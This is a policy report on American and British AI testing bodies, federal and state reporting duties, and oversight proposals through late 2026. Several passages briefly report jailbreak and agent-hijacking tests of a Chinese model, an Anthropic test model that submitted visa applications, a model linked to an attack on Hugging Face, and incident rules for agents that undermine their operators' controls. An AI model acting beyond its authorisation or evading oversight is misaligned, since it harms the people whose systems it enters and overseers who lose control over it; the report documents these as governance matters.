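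When Burnham became prime minister in July 2026, he abolished the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed the institute, and moved the institute to the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the work of government. The Institute for Government, a think tank, criticised the change, saying the old department had "made sense". The move brought the AI Security Institute closer to the prime minister, who was quoting its advice in Parliament four months later. But Burnham didn't need an Act of Parliament to move it, and a later prime minister could close it without one.

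## The US centre from AI Safety Institute to CAISSI

The US centre is as old as its British counterpart and was also set up without a law. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the Commerce Department created it in November 2023 at the direction of President Joe Biden. The department put it inside NIST, the measurement agency that runs the face recognition tests, and called it the US AI Safety Institute. It has had two more names under President Donald Trump, and in November 2026 it was still looking for a permanent director after more than three months without one.

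### From safety to national security

The institute's original tasks were to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of AI models, to develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and to give researchers places to test for new risks and known harms. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it test their major new models before and after release. The agreements were voluntary, like those in Britain. By the end of the year the institute had published results from tests it ran with UK AISI on one model from each company.

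Trump returned to office in January 2025. Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, left the next month, and the press reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss about 500 recently hired employees. The institute was little more than a year old, so nearly all its staff were recent hires. But FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers* puts the institute's funding at $10 million in fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two years before.

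In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he said that national security had long served as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The statement lists six tasks for the centre, none of which includes the word "safety".

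| Subject | Tasks in 2023 | Tasks in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards | Safety, security and testing of models | Security of AI systems; voluntary standards for industry |
| Testing | New risks and known harms | "Demonstrable" risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons |
| AI-generated content | Standards for authenticating it | Not mentioned |
| Foreign AI | Not a separate task | Capabilities and adoption of foreign systems; backdoors and hidden influence |
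| Foreign governments | Not a separate task | Resisting "burdensome" regulation of American technology |

The change resembles one Britain made four months earlier, when UK AISI dropped its work on bias and put "security" in its name. Both countries kept testing for dangerous abilities and kept the voluntary agreements that made the tests possible. The new American list of tasks differs mainly in its focus on rivals, since half of the tasks concern foreign systems or governments.

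In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House gave the centre more work of the same kind. The centre was to work with developers to test their frontier models for national security risks, look for backdoors in foreign models, and study how closely Chinese models follow the Communist Party's positions, publishing those studies where appropriate.

### What the centre produced

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models, according to *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* (Edwards, 2026). Developers often supplied versions of the models with weaker safeguards or none, as they do for UK AISI. The centre had also begun an initiative on standards for AI agents and was working with the nonprofit OpenMined on ways to evaluate AI systems while keeping data confidential.

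That month it signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which brought the number of developers it had signed up since 2024 to five. The agreements cover tests before and after release, allow tests in classified settings, and let experts from other agencies take part through the TRAINS Taskforce. NIST said the agreements built on earlier partnerships, which it had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the Action Plan.

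Under its second name, the centre published assessments mainly of Chinese models, including one on DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and another on DeepSeek V4 Pro in May 2026. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) shows in detail how such a study works. Z.ai, a Beijing company, released the open-weight model GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. The centre downloaded it and ran it on its own cloud servers. It first reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to check that it had set the model up properly.

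It then compared GLM-5.2 with other models on nine tests of capability, including these six (scores in per cent):

| Test | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench: attacking flaws in the engine that runs code in the Chrome browser | 21.4 | – | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| CTF-Archive: finding hidden flags | 39.3 | 32 (estimate) | 48.4 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
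| PortBench: rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing faults in real software | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| GPQA Diamond: graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 90.4 | 90.9 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| OTIS-AIME: school competition mathematics | 98.6 | 97.1 | 97.1 | 100.0 | 99.5 |

The models score close to the maximum on the science and mathematics tests, so PortBench is more informative. The centre wrote it and has not published it, so no developer can have trained a model on its tasks. GLM-5.2 trails Claude Opus 4.8 by 19 points on PortBench, about three times the standard error of the difference, but by only 12 on SWE-bench Verified, whose problems had leaked. Z.ai had claimed that its model's ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, but the centre found it significantly weaker on PortBench than the older Opus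 4.6. An agency without its own tests would have had little evidence against the company's claim.

To combine the results, the centre used item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each task together. It allows a comparison even when some models have not attempted every task. On the resulting scale, a lead of *d* points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task as follows:

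*odds ratio* = 10^(*d* ÷ 400)

If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model 200 points ahead of it would have about a 76% chance, and a model 400 points ahead would have about a 91% chance. By this measure, GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at its release and about as capable as GPT-5.2, which was six months older. On cyber tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. UK AISI estimated the same gap at four to seven months.

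The centre tested the American models with their outer filters off, as UK AISI does. This is useful to officials who want to know how far ahead American companies are, but it also meant that even a study of a Chinese model relied on American developers' goodwill.

The results on safeguards were mixed. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests about cyberattacks, even when the testers added "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get round a refusal. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved building a working attack without any stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. None of 31 publicly known attacks hijacked it while it worked as an agent with email and documents. These results are of some use to a business assessing the model as Z.ai supplies it, but much less useful for judging what a determined criminal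 could do, because anyone who runs an open-weight model can train the refusals out of it.

### From Burns to Fall

The centre kept losing its leaders while the testers were doing this work. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, as director. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House removed him four days into the job. Mitchell, citing sources close to the matter, reports instead that Burns was still going through the hiring formalities when the department selected someone else. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times, supports Transformer's account. Its sources say that the White House abruptly asked Burns to resign, and that some officials attributed this to the administration's feud with Anthropic, which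 had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology.

The department then chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He was director when the centre announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. By the end of that month, White House officials had told the centre to remove the announcement from its website while they finished an executive order on testing advanced AI.

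Trump signed the order on 2 June. It required the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's cybersecurity agency to build a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities. Some officials complained that the centre was already doing this work. In the following days, administration officials, including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross, told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models. A national security memo from the same period left the centre out of its section on AI threats.

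OpenAI lobbied for the centre and called for it to have more money and responsibilities, partly out of self-interest. It had worked with the centre for years, whereas security agencies might judge a model risky and slow its release. In a letter of 26 June, the Republican senator Ted Budd asked Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology director, to let the centre publish its research "to the extent possible" (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help other researchers, and that the studies of DeepSeek had helped American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese products. He did not object to a role for the NSA and wanted it to work with the centre.

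The centre seems to have had little influence even on questions it had studied. In the summer the government used export controls to block Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Transformer reports that the centre seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that Fall received a briefing on its abilities. But the outcome depended on a contest between advisers and cabinet members, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and the president's chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

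Fall resigned in July after about three months. *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reported on 21 July that NIST's director, Arvind Raman, would run the centre in the meantime. The Commerce Department gave no reason for the resignation and expected to name a successor within weeks, according to *Federal AI Standards Director Resigns Three Months After Appointment* (Morris). Raman was still doing both jobs in November.

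### What the order to stop publishing covers

On 17 July, more than five weeks after the Journal reported the order, the centre published its assessment of GLM-5.2, according to NIST's announcement, *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). The centre had finished the work on 8 July, but the document includes a valuation of Z.ai from 17 July. Someone was still updating it on the day it was published, which makes an accidental release unlikely.

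So the halt was not absolute. From the start it applied only to publication, while testing continued inside the government. Officials said it would last while agencies put the executive order into effect. They may have exempted Chinese models, in line with the Action Plan and Budd's letter, or cleared only the GLM-5.2 report. An exemption for all Chinese models would probably have led to more such reports, yet GLM-5.2 was still the assessment displayed on the centre's web page in late November. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, published on 8 November, states that the centre has stopped publishing its research and that in August members of Congress began asking why. The evidence fits a general halt on publishing model assessments since June, with one known exception.

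The exception is odd because the GLM-5.2 report also includes the centre's scores for Claude Mythos Preview, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. It shows, for example, that Mythos Preview obtained more than half of the available flags on ExploitBench. The halt has therefore kept back full reports on American models, but not every result. It also hides problems that scores alone would not reveal, such as how easily someone could get round a model's safeguards against biological misuse.

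Protect Democracy Project, a nonprofit, sued for documents about the government's voluntary testing scheme and reached an agreement with the administration in September. Cairncross's office later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### A third name and a move towards the White House

In the autumn the centre became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump prefers "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence", and Radar Online's *Donald Trump Declares He's '100 Percent in Favor of Super Intelligence'* (2026) reports that an executive order told federal agencies to use his term. NIST's general page on the subject, *Super intelligence* (2017), was last changed on 30 September 2026, so the new term probably appeared around then.

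This renaming changed much less than Lutnick's did. The task list in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* is the same as the June 2025 list, except for "SI" in place of "AI" and a couple of small edits. It still includes voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks.

A more important change concerned who directs the centre's staff. On 12 October CNA, a Singaporean broadcaster, carried a Reuters summary of a report that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where AI decisions are made. Lutnick had invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months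 earlier, at about the time Burns was removed. If that is right, Cairncross had already been invited to help run the centre when he told it to stop publishing, and the White House did not simply take control from the department.

The Associated Press then reported, citing two anonymous former government officials, that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. This may be the October plan in operation or a broader arrangement. Neither account says that the centre has left the Commerce Department, and NIST still hosts its web page.

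### The Super Intelligence Force

Meanwhile Trump had set up a new body above all the agencies involved, the Super Intelligence Force, which he announced on 4 October. It is to coordinate the government's work on AI and keep the country ahead. WBOI's *Trump names national intelligence chief Jay Clayton as new AI czar* identifies its leader as Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence and a former head of the Securities and Exchange Commission. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson of the Federal Trade Commission, Scott Kupor of the government's personnel office and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. Vice President JD Vance and Bessent are also members, according to Carter (2026), in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*.

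The force adopted its charter on 15 October, which started a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI. That period ends on 12 February 2027. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) describes the force's first plans. The President's science advisers will write a report on AI risks, covering cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and the control of models. Michael will build a system for companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Clayton and Cairncross will run a working group on the self-policing accord that AI companies signed in September.

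The force's first case was an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Its leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or inadequate fixes, but the meeting did not cover new laws or rules, so it is unclear what the force would do to a company that reported late. The choice of writers for the risk report also deserves some caution. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's former AI adviser, co-chairs the council of advisers and has warned that overzealous testing of models could hinder innovation. He may be right, but the centre's testers have more direct knowledge of what current models can do.

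In November the Justice Department launched the similarly named Super Intelligence Task Force. It will work with Clayton to protect American AI technology from foreign states, criminals and fraudsters, according to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026). The task force handles law enforcement and does not test models.

Members of the force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic on 3 December. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the dates that the White House announced:

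- **By 31 December 2026:** each company forms an internal team and hires an external auditor to monitor the safety of its models. It also announces a process for checking that models do not enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- **By 31 January 2027:** each company has minimum standards for its internal controls, and aims to have an independent committee of its board meet to review compliance.

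Outsiders can check whether the companies meet these dates, but the commitments remain voluntary, and the companies' own staff and the auditors they hire do the monitoring. The December announcement left open what role government testing would play if companies relied on their own internal and external evaluators. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, had raised that question with the Associated Press a month earlier.

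### Ten million dollars or fifteen

Press reports give two figures for the centre's budget, and both are right. Congress appropriates $10 million a year. Transformer adds a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which finances improvements to agencies' technology, and spreads it over two years:

$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million a year

The same difference explains why UK AISI's budget is about eight times the centre's according to the Associated Press, but almost six times according to Transformer. Six times $15 million is $90 million, close to the $80 million that the Associated Press' figure implies. The smaller American figure is the better guide to future funding, because the loan covers only two years. At a hearing in July, Kratsios agreed that the centre could use more money, partly because companies pay testers much more. Jay Obernolte, the Republican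 congressman who sponsored a bill to give the centre a basis in law, thought the centre would eventually need about $100 million a year.

According to Transformer, UK AISI also has more than three times as many staff. Its results appear more often in developers' documents. The safety documents for GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI found and none from the American centre. These lists may overstate the difference in their work, because American testers may share some findings only through classified channels. UK AISI has also had steadier leadership and better connections. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI.

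The Americans have an advantage over Britain in access to models, because the White House could ask American developers to withhold models from UK AISI, and Britain has no comparable power over them. When the American centre has published, it has also been more open about individual models. Its GLM-5.2 report names every model and gives its scores, while UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* names none. The centre therefore lacks money, staff and influence more than it lacks access.

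### Has the centre survived?

The centre has clearly survived in a narrow sense. It has kept its place in the Commerce Department and its $10 million in funding under two presidents, and it still tests models for the same dangerous abilities. It signed agreements with three more developers after the administration had removed "safety" from the centre's name. Paul Christiano, who had led alignment work at OpenAI, was still its head of AI safety in the summer of 2026. A House committee unanimously supported Obernolte's bill. As in Britain, the emphasis on national security and rivalry with China probably helped, because it gave Republicans a reason to want the testing.

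Transformer argues that the centre was never under threat in 2026 but that the administration had sidelined it. The strongest evidence that it was sidelined is the Mythos episode, when the centre had tested the model but the decision depended on other people. The June executive order, the security memo and the choice of leaders for the Super Intelligence Force are further evidence. Morris also notes that the centre was not on the list of agencies participating in "Gold Eagle", a clearinghouse that the White House set up to find software vulnerabilities and manage access to certain AI models. Nobody in government or at an AI company has a legal duty to act on the centre's findings.

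Transformer published its analysis before the reported move to the White House, which some people think could help. If advisers close to the president make the decisions, testers who work beside them are more likely to be heard. The Associated Press reports the argument that this closeness could bring more prominence and perhaps more money. UK AISI's experience after its move to the Cabinet Office gives that argument some support. Reuters also reported in October that the centre has a role in the administration's plan to test frontier models before deployment.

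But UK AISI moved as a whole, with its directors, and kept publishing. The American plan would take three senior people from a small centre that has no permanent head. They would report to Kratsios, who has backed more funding for the centre, and to Cairncross, who helped to stop its publications. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research institute, objects that treating model safety as a national security issue encourages secrecy and pushes aside consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. Critics also fear that officials could tone down findings that embarrass the technology industry. No published evidence shows that anyone has done so, but outsiders would struggle to find out while the centre's reports remain unpublished.

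Evidence up to early December 2026 suggests that the centre still tests models but has become a weaker source of public information and independent advice. Its closeness to the White House may restore some of its influence. The best test will be the next dispute over a powerful model, which should make it clearer whether officials wait for the centre's results before they decide.

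## Compelled and voluntary disclosure in the United States

The US centre can test an unreleased model only if the developer agrees. For about a year, another part of the Commerce Department, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), could require the same companies to provide information. BIS, which also runs export controls, had this authority under an executive order that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on 20 January 2025. Since then, several states have passed reporting laws, while the federal government has relied mainly on voluntary arrangements.

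### The 2023 reporting duty

Biden's order, printed in the Federal Register (2023), the government's official journal, imposed a duty on companies that were developing "dual-use foundation models" or showed an intention to do so. These are large general-purpose models that could seriously threaten security or public health. The companies had to inform the government "on an ongoing basis" about:

- training under way or planned, and how they protected it from attackers;
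- who owned and held each model's weights (its parameters), and how they secured them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to get harmful behaviour out of a model, and what the company had done in response.

Until NIST wrote guidance on red-team tests, companies had to report any they had run on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities, influencing events and self-replication. But this part of the order did not require them to run such tests, so a company that had not tested for a dangerous ability had nothing to report about it.

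Under a separate duty, anyone who acquired, built or owned a very large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power. The order set provisional thresholds for both duties and required the Commerce Secretary to update them.

| Subject of the report | Threshold |
|---|---|
| A general model | More than 10²⁶ operations in training |
| A model trained mainly on biological sequences, such as DNA | More than 10²³ operations in training |
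| A computing cluster | A theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations a second, in one data centre with fast internal links |

A cluster at the threshold that ran at 40% of its maximum speed would reach the general model threshold in about a month:

10²⁶ ÷ (0.4 × 10²⁰) = 2.5 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 29 days

A cluster half that size would need about 58 days. Its owner would not have had to report the hardware, but the developer would still have had to report the training, so the two duties together covered more than either did alone. A company could have avoided the duty to report clusters by spreading its chips over several sites, because the definition covered only machines in a single data centre.

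The order also required Commerce to propose rules for cloud companies, which rent out computing power. The rules would have required these companies to report foreign customers who used that power to train large models that could help with cyberattacks. Such a report comes from the owner of the machines, so it does not depend on the developer's honesty.

### A wartime law applied to AI

Congress had not passed a law about AI reporting, so the Biden administration relied on the Defense Production Act, which dates from the Korean War and lets the president obtain information to study whether American industry can support national defence. In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), Commerce said that makers of military equipment and cybersecurity software were starting to use AI, so the government needed to know which companies were building large models, whether the models were reliable,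 and how well the companies protected them. Commerce said the government also needed to prepare for enemies who might use the models to develop weapons.

The Mercatus Center, a research centre that favours free markets, argued that parts of the order exceeded the president's authority. It said that the act defines national defence narrowly and that earlier presidents had used it for shortages and production crises involving physical goods. It also argued that using the act to supervise AI would set a bad precedent.

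The objection has some merit. If a technology's possible usefulness to the armed forces is enough to invoke the act, the act could justify continuous reporting on almost any software. But the text explicitly allows industry studies, and its definition of national defence includes homeland security. Commerce probably had the authority to ask who owned large clusters, since that resembles an ordinary industrial survey. A permanent duty to report safety tests was harder to justify under the act.

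Critics also objected to how the proposed rule selected companies. Omaar (2024), writing for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, criticized the use of compute thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*. Commerce expected to revise its thresholds, and it would have had to do so often to keep up with better algorithms.

### One survey and an unfinished rule

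On 26 January 2024, two days before the order's deadline, BIS issued a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing or planning to develop such models. By September it said it had collected the information the order called for. The act protects confidential answers, so outsiders cannot judge how good the answers were or whether officials used them.

The proposed rule of 11 September 2024 would have turned this single measurement into regular monitoring by requiring companies to report each quarter on their activities that quarter and their plans for the next six months. Officials would normally have learned of a large training run before it started. A company that no longer met the conditions would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that nothing had changed, making it harder to drop out unnoticed. Companies would also have had to answer BIS's follow-up questions,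 according to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*.

The public comment period closed on 11 October, and Commerce had not issued a final rule when Trump took office. He revoked Biden's order on his first day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The revocation removed the instruction to collect reports but did not change the Defense Production Act, so a later president could try the same approach as long as Congress keeps the act in force.

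### California, New York and Illinois

State legislatures have created reporting duties that a president cannot revoke. California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. Both laws focus on developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and their main duties apply to companies with yearly revenue above $500 million.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
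|---|---|---|
| Main contents | A published safety framework, reports on new models, incident reports, and summaries of risks from internal use | Published safety protocols and incident reports |
| Deadline for incidents | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours after the developer determines that an incident has occurred |
| Recipient of incident reports | The Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
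| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |

California counts the compute used for reinforcement learning and other later training towards its threshold. Every three months, developers normally send the state a summary of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries are valuable because they cover the stage that governments see least. But they contain the company's own assessment, and the state has no right to test the models.

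SB 53 defines a critical safety incident narrowly, covering catastrophic harm, loss of control that causes death or injury, and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. The Medicare breach injured nobody, so OpenAI probably did not have to report it to California. If the law had covered the breach, the 15-day reporting deadline would have been 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Australia. But the report would have gone to California, and Australia would have seen it only if California had passed it on.

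California's Office of Emergency Services deals mainly with disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. It can receive an urgent warning and alert other agencies, but it would have to hire or borrow AI specialists to judge whether a developer has understood its own model's behaviour. New York is better placed because its office will work on AI developers full-time, though it will be part of a department that supervises banks and insurers. Illinois' SB 315 requires annual audits from 2028. An auditor can compare a company's claims with its internal records, which an official who has only the company's report cannot do.

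### The federal campaign against state laws

In December 2025 Trump ordered the Commerce Secretary to identify, within 90 days, "onerous" state AI laws and those that a federal task force should challenge. The list had to include laws that may compel AI companies to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment, which protects free speech (Federal Register, 2025). The Commerce Department had itself compelled AI companies to disclose information less than two years earlier.

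The constitutional argument is stronger against a law that makes a company publish its views on risk than against one that makes it send a confidential accident report to an agency, because the first more closely resembles compelled speech. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order; a court must strike it down or Congress must override it. The threat could still discourage other states from passing laws and give companies a reason to do no more than existing laws require.

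The June 2026 order on frontier models does not mention state AI laws, but Lathrop GPM's *New Executive Order Signals Evolving Federal Approach to AI* describes it as building on the December order. The administration was arguing against a patchwork of state rules while its own system for frontier models remained voluntary.

### The June order and its unpublished framework

Trump's order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), gave the agencies 60 days to build the classified cyber benchmark, set the threshold for a "covered frontier model", and design a voluntary framework for access to such models. The director of the NSA decides which models qualify after consulting other officials.

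A participating developer can ask whether its model qualifies. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", whom the government and the developer choose together. These partners get early access so that they can, for example, strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure. The order states that it does not authorise any compulsory licence or approval for new models.

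Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one draft of the order had a 90-day period instead of 30 days, and that an early draft would have made the review mandatory. Thirty days is long enough to run existing tests but too short to build new ones like UK AISI's Zero Energy range. Because 30 days is a maximum, a developer could offer much less time.

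The order also misses some of the models that matter most. Its benchmark measures cyber abilities, so a model that could help make a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify. The access period is tied to a planned release, so it is unclear whether the framework covers a model the developer intends to keep for itself, such as the one mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack.

The agencies finished the framework on time, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). On 4 August officials discussed it with companies including Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that the White House planned to show the details only to participating companies, so even America's allies did not know whether they could become trusted partners. The framework was still unpublished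 on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Forlini (2026), in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objecting to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. There are good reasons to keep the cyber tests secret, since developers could train models to pass published tests and attackers could learn from them. Those reasons do not apply to the rules on who may take part, how long reviews last, or what happens after a bad result.

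The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both helps set the threshold and then decides which models have crossed it. It suggests that government-funded research centres check the assessments, since they already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers. It also calls for NIST to publish the criteria for trusted partners. These changes would let outsiders check how the system works without revealing the tests, but they would take some extra time, and the review can last no more than 30 days.

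### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026) describes the accord as a one-page document with four layers of oversight. Each company monitors its models during training and use, and an internal team checks that this monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator examines the controls. An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes any problems.

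None of these layers sends information to the government. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord also does not create a common, government-appointed auditor or specify a testing method. The Accord could still improve what governments learn later, because a company with good internal monitoring will notice more incidents that it can report. The companies' first deadline is 31 December 2026.

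Trump called the Accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* notes that the text leaves open the possibility of making its measures law. The leaders of Microsoft and AMD attended the meeting but did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that Microsoft had agreed in May to let the centre test its models, so not signing does not necessarily mean opposing oversight.

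In October the centre, the NSA and the cybersecurity agency added ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* reports that the practices cover agents that act without instructions and undermine their operators' controls. They include watching for unexpected activity, shutting down undesired behaviour, confirming that the problem is contained before agents resume work, and notifying the government. The practices fit the Hugging Face and Medicare incidents better than California's definition does, but companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

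### The Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law, confirmed on 30 September that it was conducting an inquiry into AI companies. It did not need a new AI law for this, because section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order companies to answer written questions even when it is not accusing them of anything. In an investigation, it can also demand documents and testimony.

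The FTC can therefore compel answers from a company that has signed no agreement. If a developer told customers that it kept its agents under control while its own records showed otherwise, the FTC could investigate this as deception. But its powers come from laws about business conduct, and a developer may not break any of them by having an unreleased model with a dangerous ability. An inquiry also ends, whereas BIS's quarterly reports would have continued. The FTC's head, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so he could pass what the commission learns to the officials who coordinate AI policy.

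### What compulsion adds

Compulsion is usually defended as a way to reach companies that would rather not cooperate. The 2024 survey could do this because BIS chose the companies and they had to answer. But the largest developers do not always resist compulsion. The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models* reports that, on the day Trump signed the June order, OpenAI called for mandatory testing of the most powerful models before release. It suggests that OpenAI had commercial reasons as well as safety concerns, because such reviews would favour rich companies and could keep cheaper Chinese models out of the American market. Compulsion matters more for developers the government has not yet noticed, and the cluster duty could have helped officials find them.

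Supporters also expect a legal duty to survive a dispute between a company and the government. The American evidence is mixed. In 2026 the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Anthropic sued. Yet the centre apparently still tested Anthropic's new model, and the company praised the June order. The voluntary agreements of 2024 also outlasted the change of president, unlike the compulsory reports. The reporting duty was fragile because it rested on an executive order, which is easier to remove than a statute like California's.

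But Anthropic's cooperation may not have been entirely voluntary. Forlini reports that the government used its June export controls to keep Mythos 5 and Fable 5 off the market until it had worked with the company on the models' security. Other developers will remember this when they decide whether to volunteer their next models. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in comments published by Tom's Hardware that the government's role in choosing trusted partners could allow it to punish companies it disagrees with. A law with published criteria would give a company some protection, because the company could show a court that officials had treated it differently from its rivals.

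Developers have so far given governments more access voluntarily than under compulsion. BIS asked for documents, whereas the centre and UK AISI have run models with their safeguards off. Testing a model directly can reveal abilities that its developer missed. The Biden administration chose to ask for less than the Defense Production Act allows, which includes inspections of premises and sworn testimony. The EU AI Office has legal powers to demand access to the models themselves.

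The speed of disclosure depends on what officials want to know. The centre can start testing as soon as a developer hands over a model, but quarterly reports would be useless for stopping an attack under way. A legal deadline would probably speed up incident reports. OpenAI had no duty to tell Australia about the Medicare breach and took 29 days to do so, far longer than New York's 72-hour deadline.

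The evidence is less clear on whether compulsory or voluntary disclosure is more candid. A company may be franker with testers who cannot punish it, and lawyers tend to make compulsory reports as short as the rules allow. But a voluntary arrangement also lets a company say nothing. Penalties for false or missing reports and protection for employees who speak up make it riskier for a company to withhold information. These measures work best for simple facts, such as whether a training run took place, and less well for estimates, such as how much AI has accelerated a company's research, which leave far more room for honest disagreement.

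Compelled and voluntary disclosure both put trade secrets at risk. BIS promised to keep reports confidential, and the June order calls for rules on cybersecurity, insider threats and intellectual property, but leaks would still be possible. A government file describing how every leading developer protects its model weights would be very useful to a thief, even without the weights. Officials can reduce the risk by collecting only what they need and by inspecting the most sensitive records at the company instead of copying them. They can also publish industry totals, which inform the public without revealing any one company's secrets.

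The law could sensibly require companies to report facts they already have and can state briefly, such as planned training runs, the location of large clusters and serious incidents. Voluntary agreements between developers and testers could cover work that needs the developer's active help. The states have begun to require companies to report some of these facts, but a state agency has no access to classified intelligence and little influence over the armed forces or export controls. Only Congress can create a federal reporting requirement that a new president cannot revoke.

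## Proposals in Congress for a federal AI oversight body

Since 2023, members of Congress have proposed laws to create a federal AI oversight body, but Congress had not passed any by early December 2026. The proposals differ most in what officials could do if they learned that a model was dangerous. Some would let officials keep the model off the market, while others would give them little more power than the US centre's staff have now.

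### Approval before release

In September 2023, Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, published a one-page framework for an AI law. They proposed an independent oversight body to license companies that develop sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4, or models for risky uses, such as face recognition. The body would be able to audit companies that applied for a licence. The framework did not include a budget or a compute threshold.

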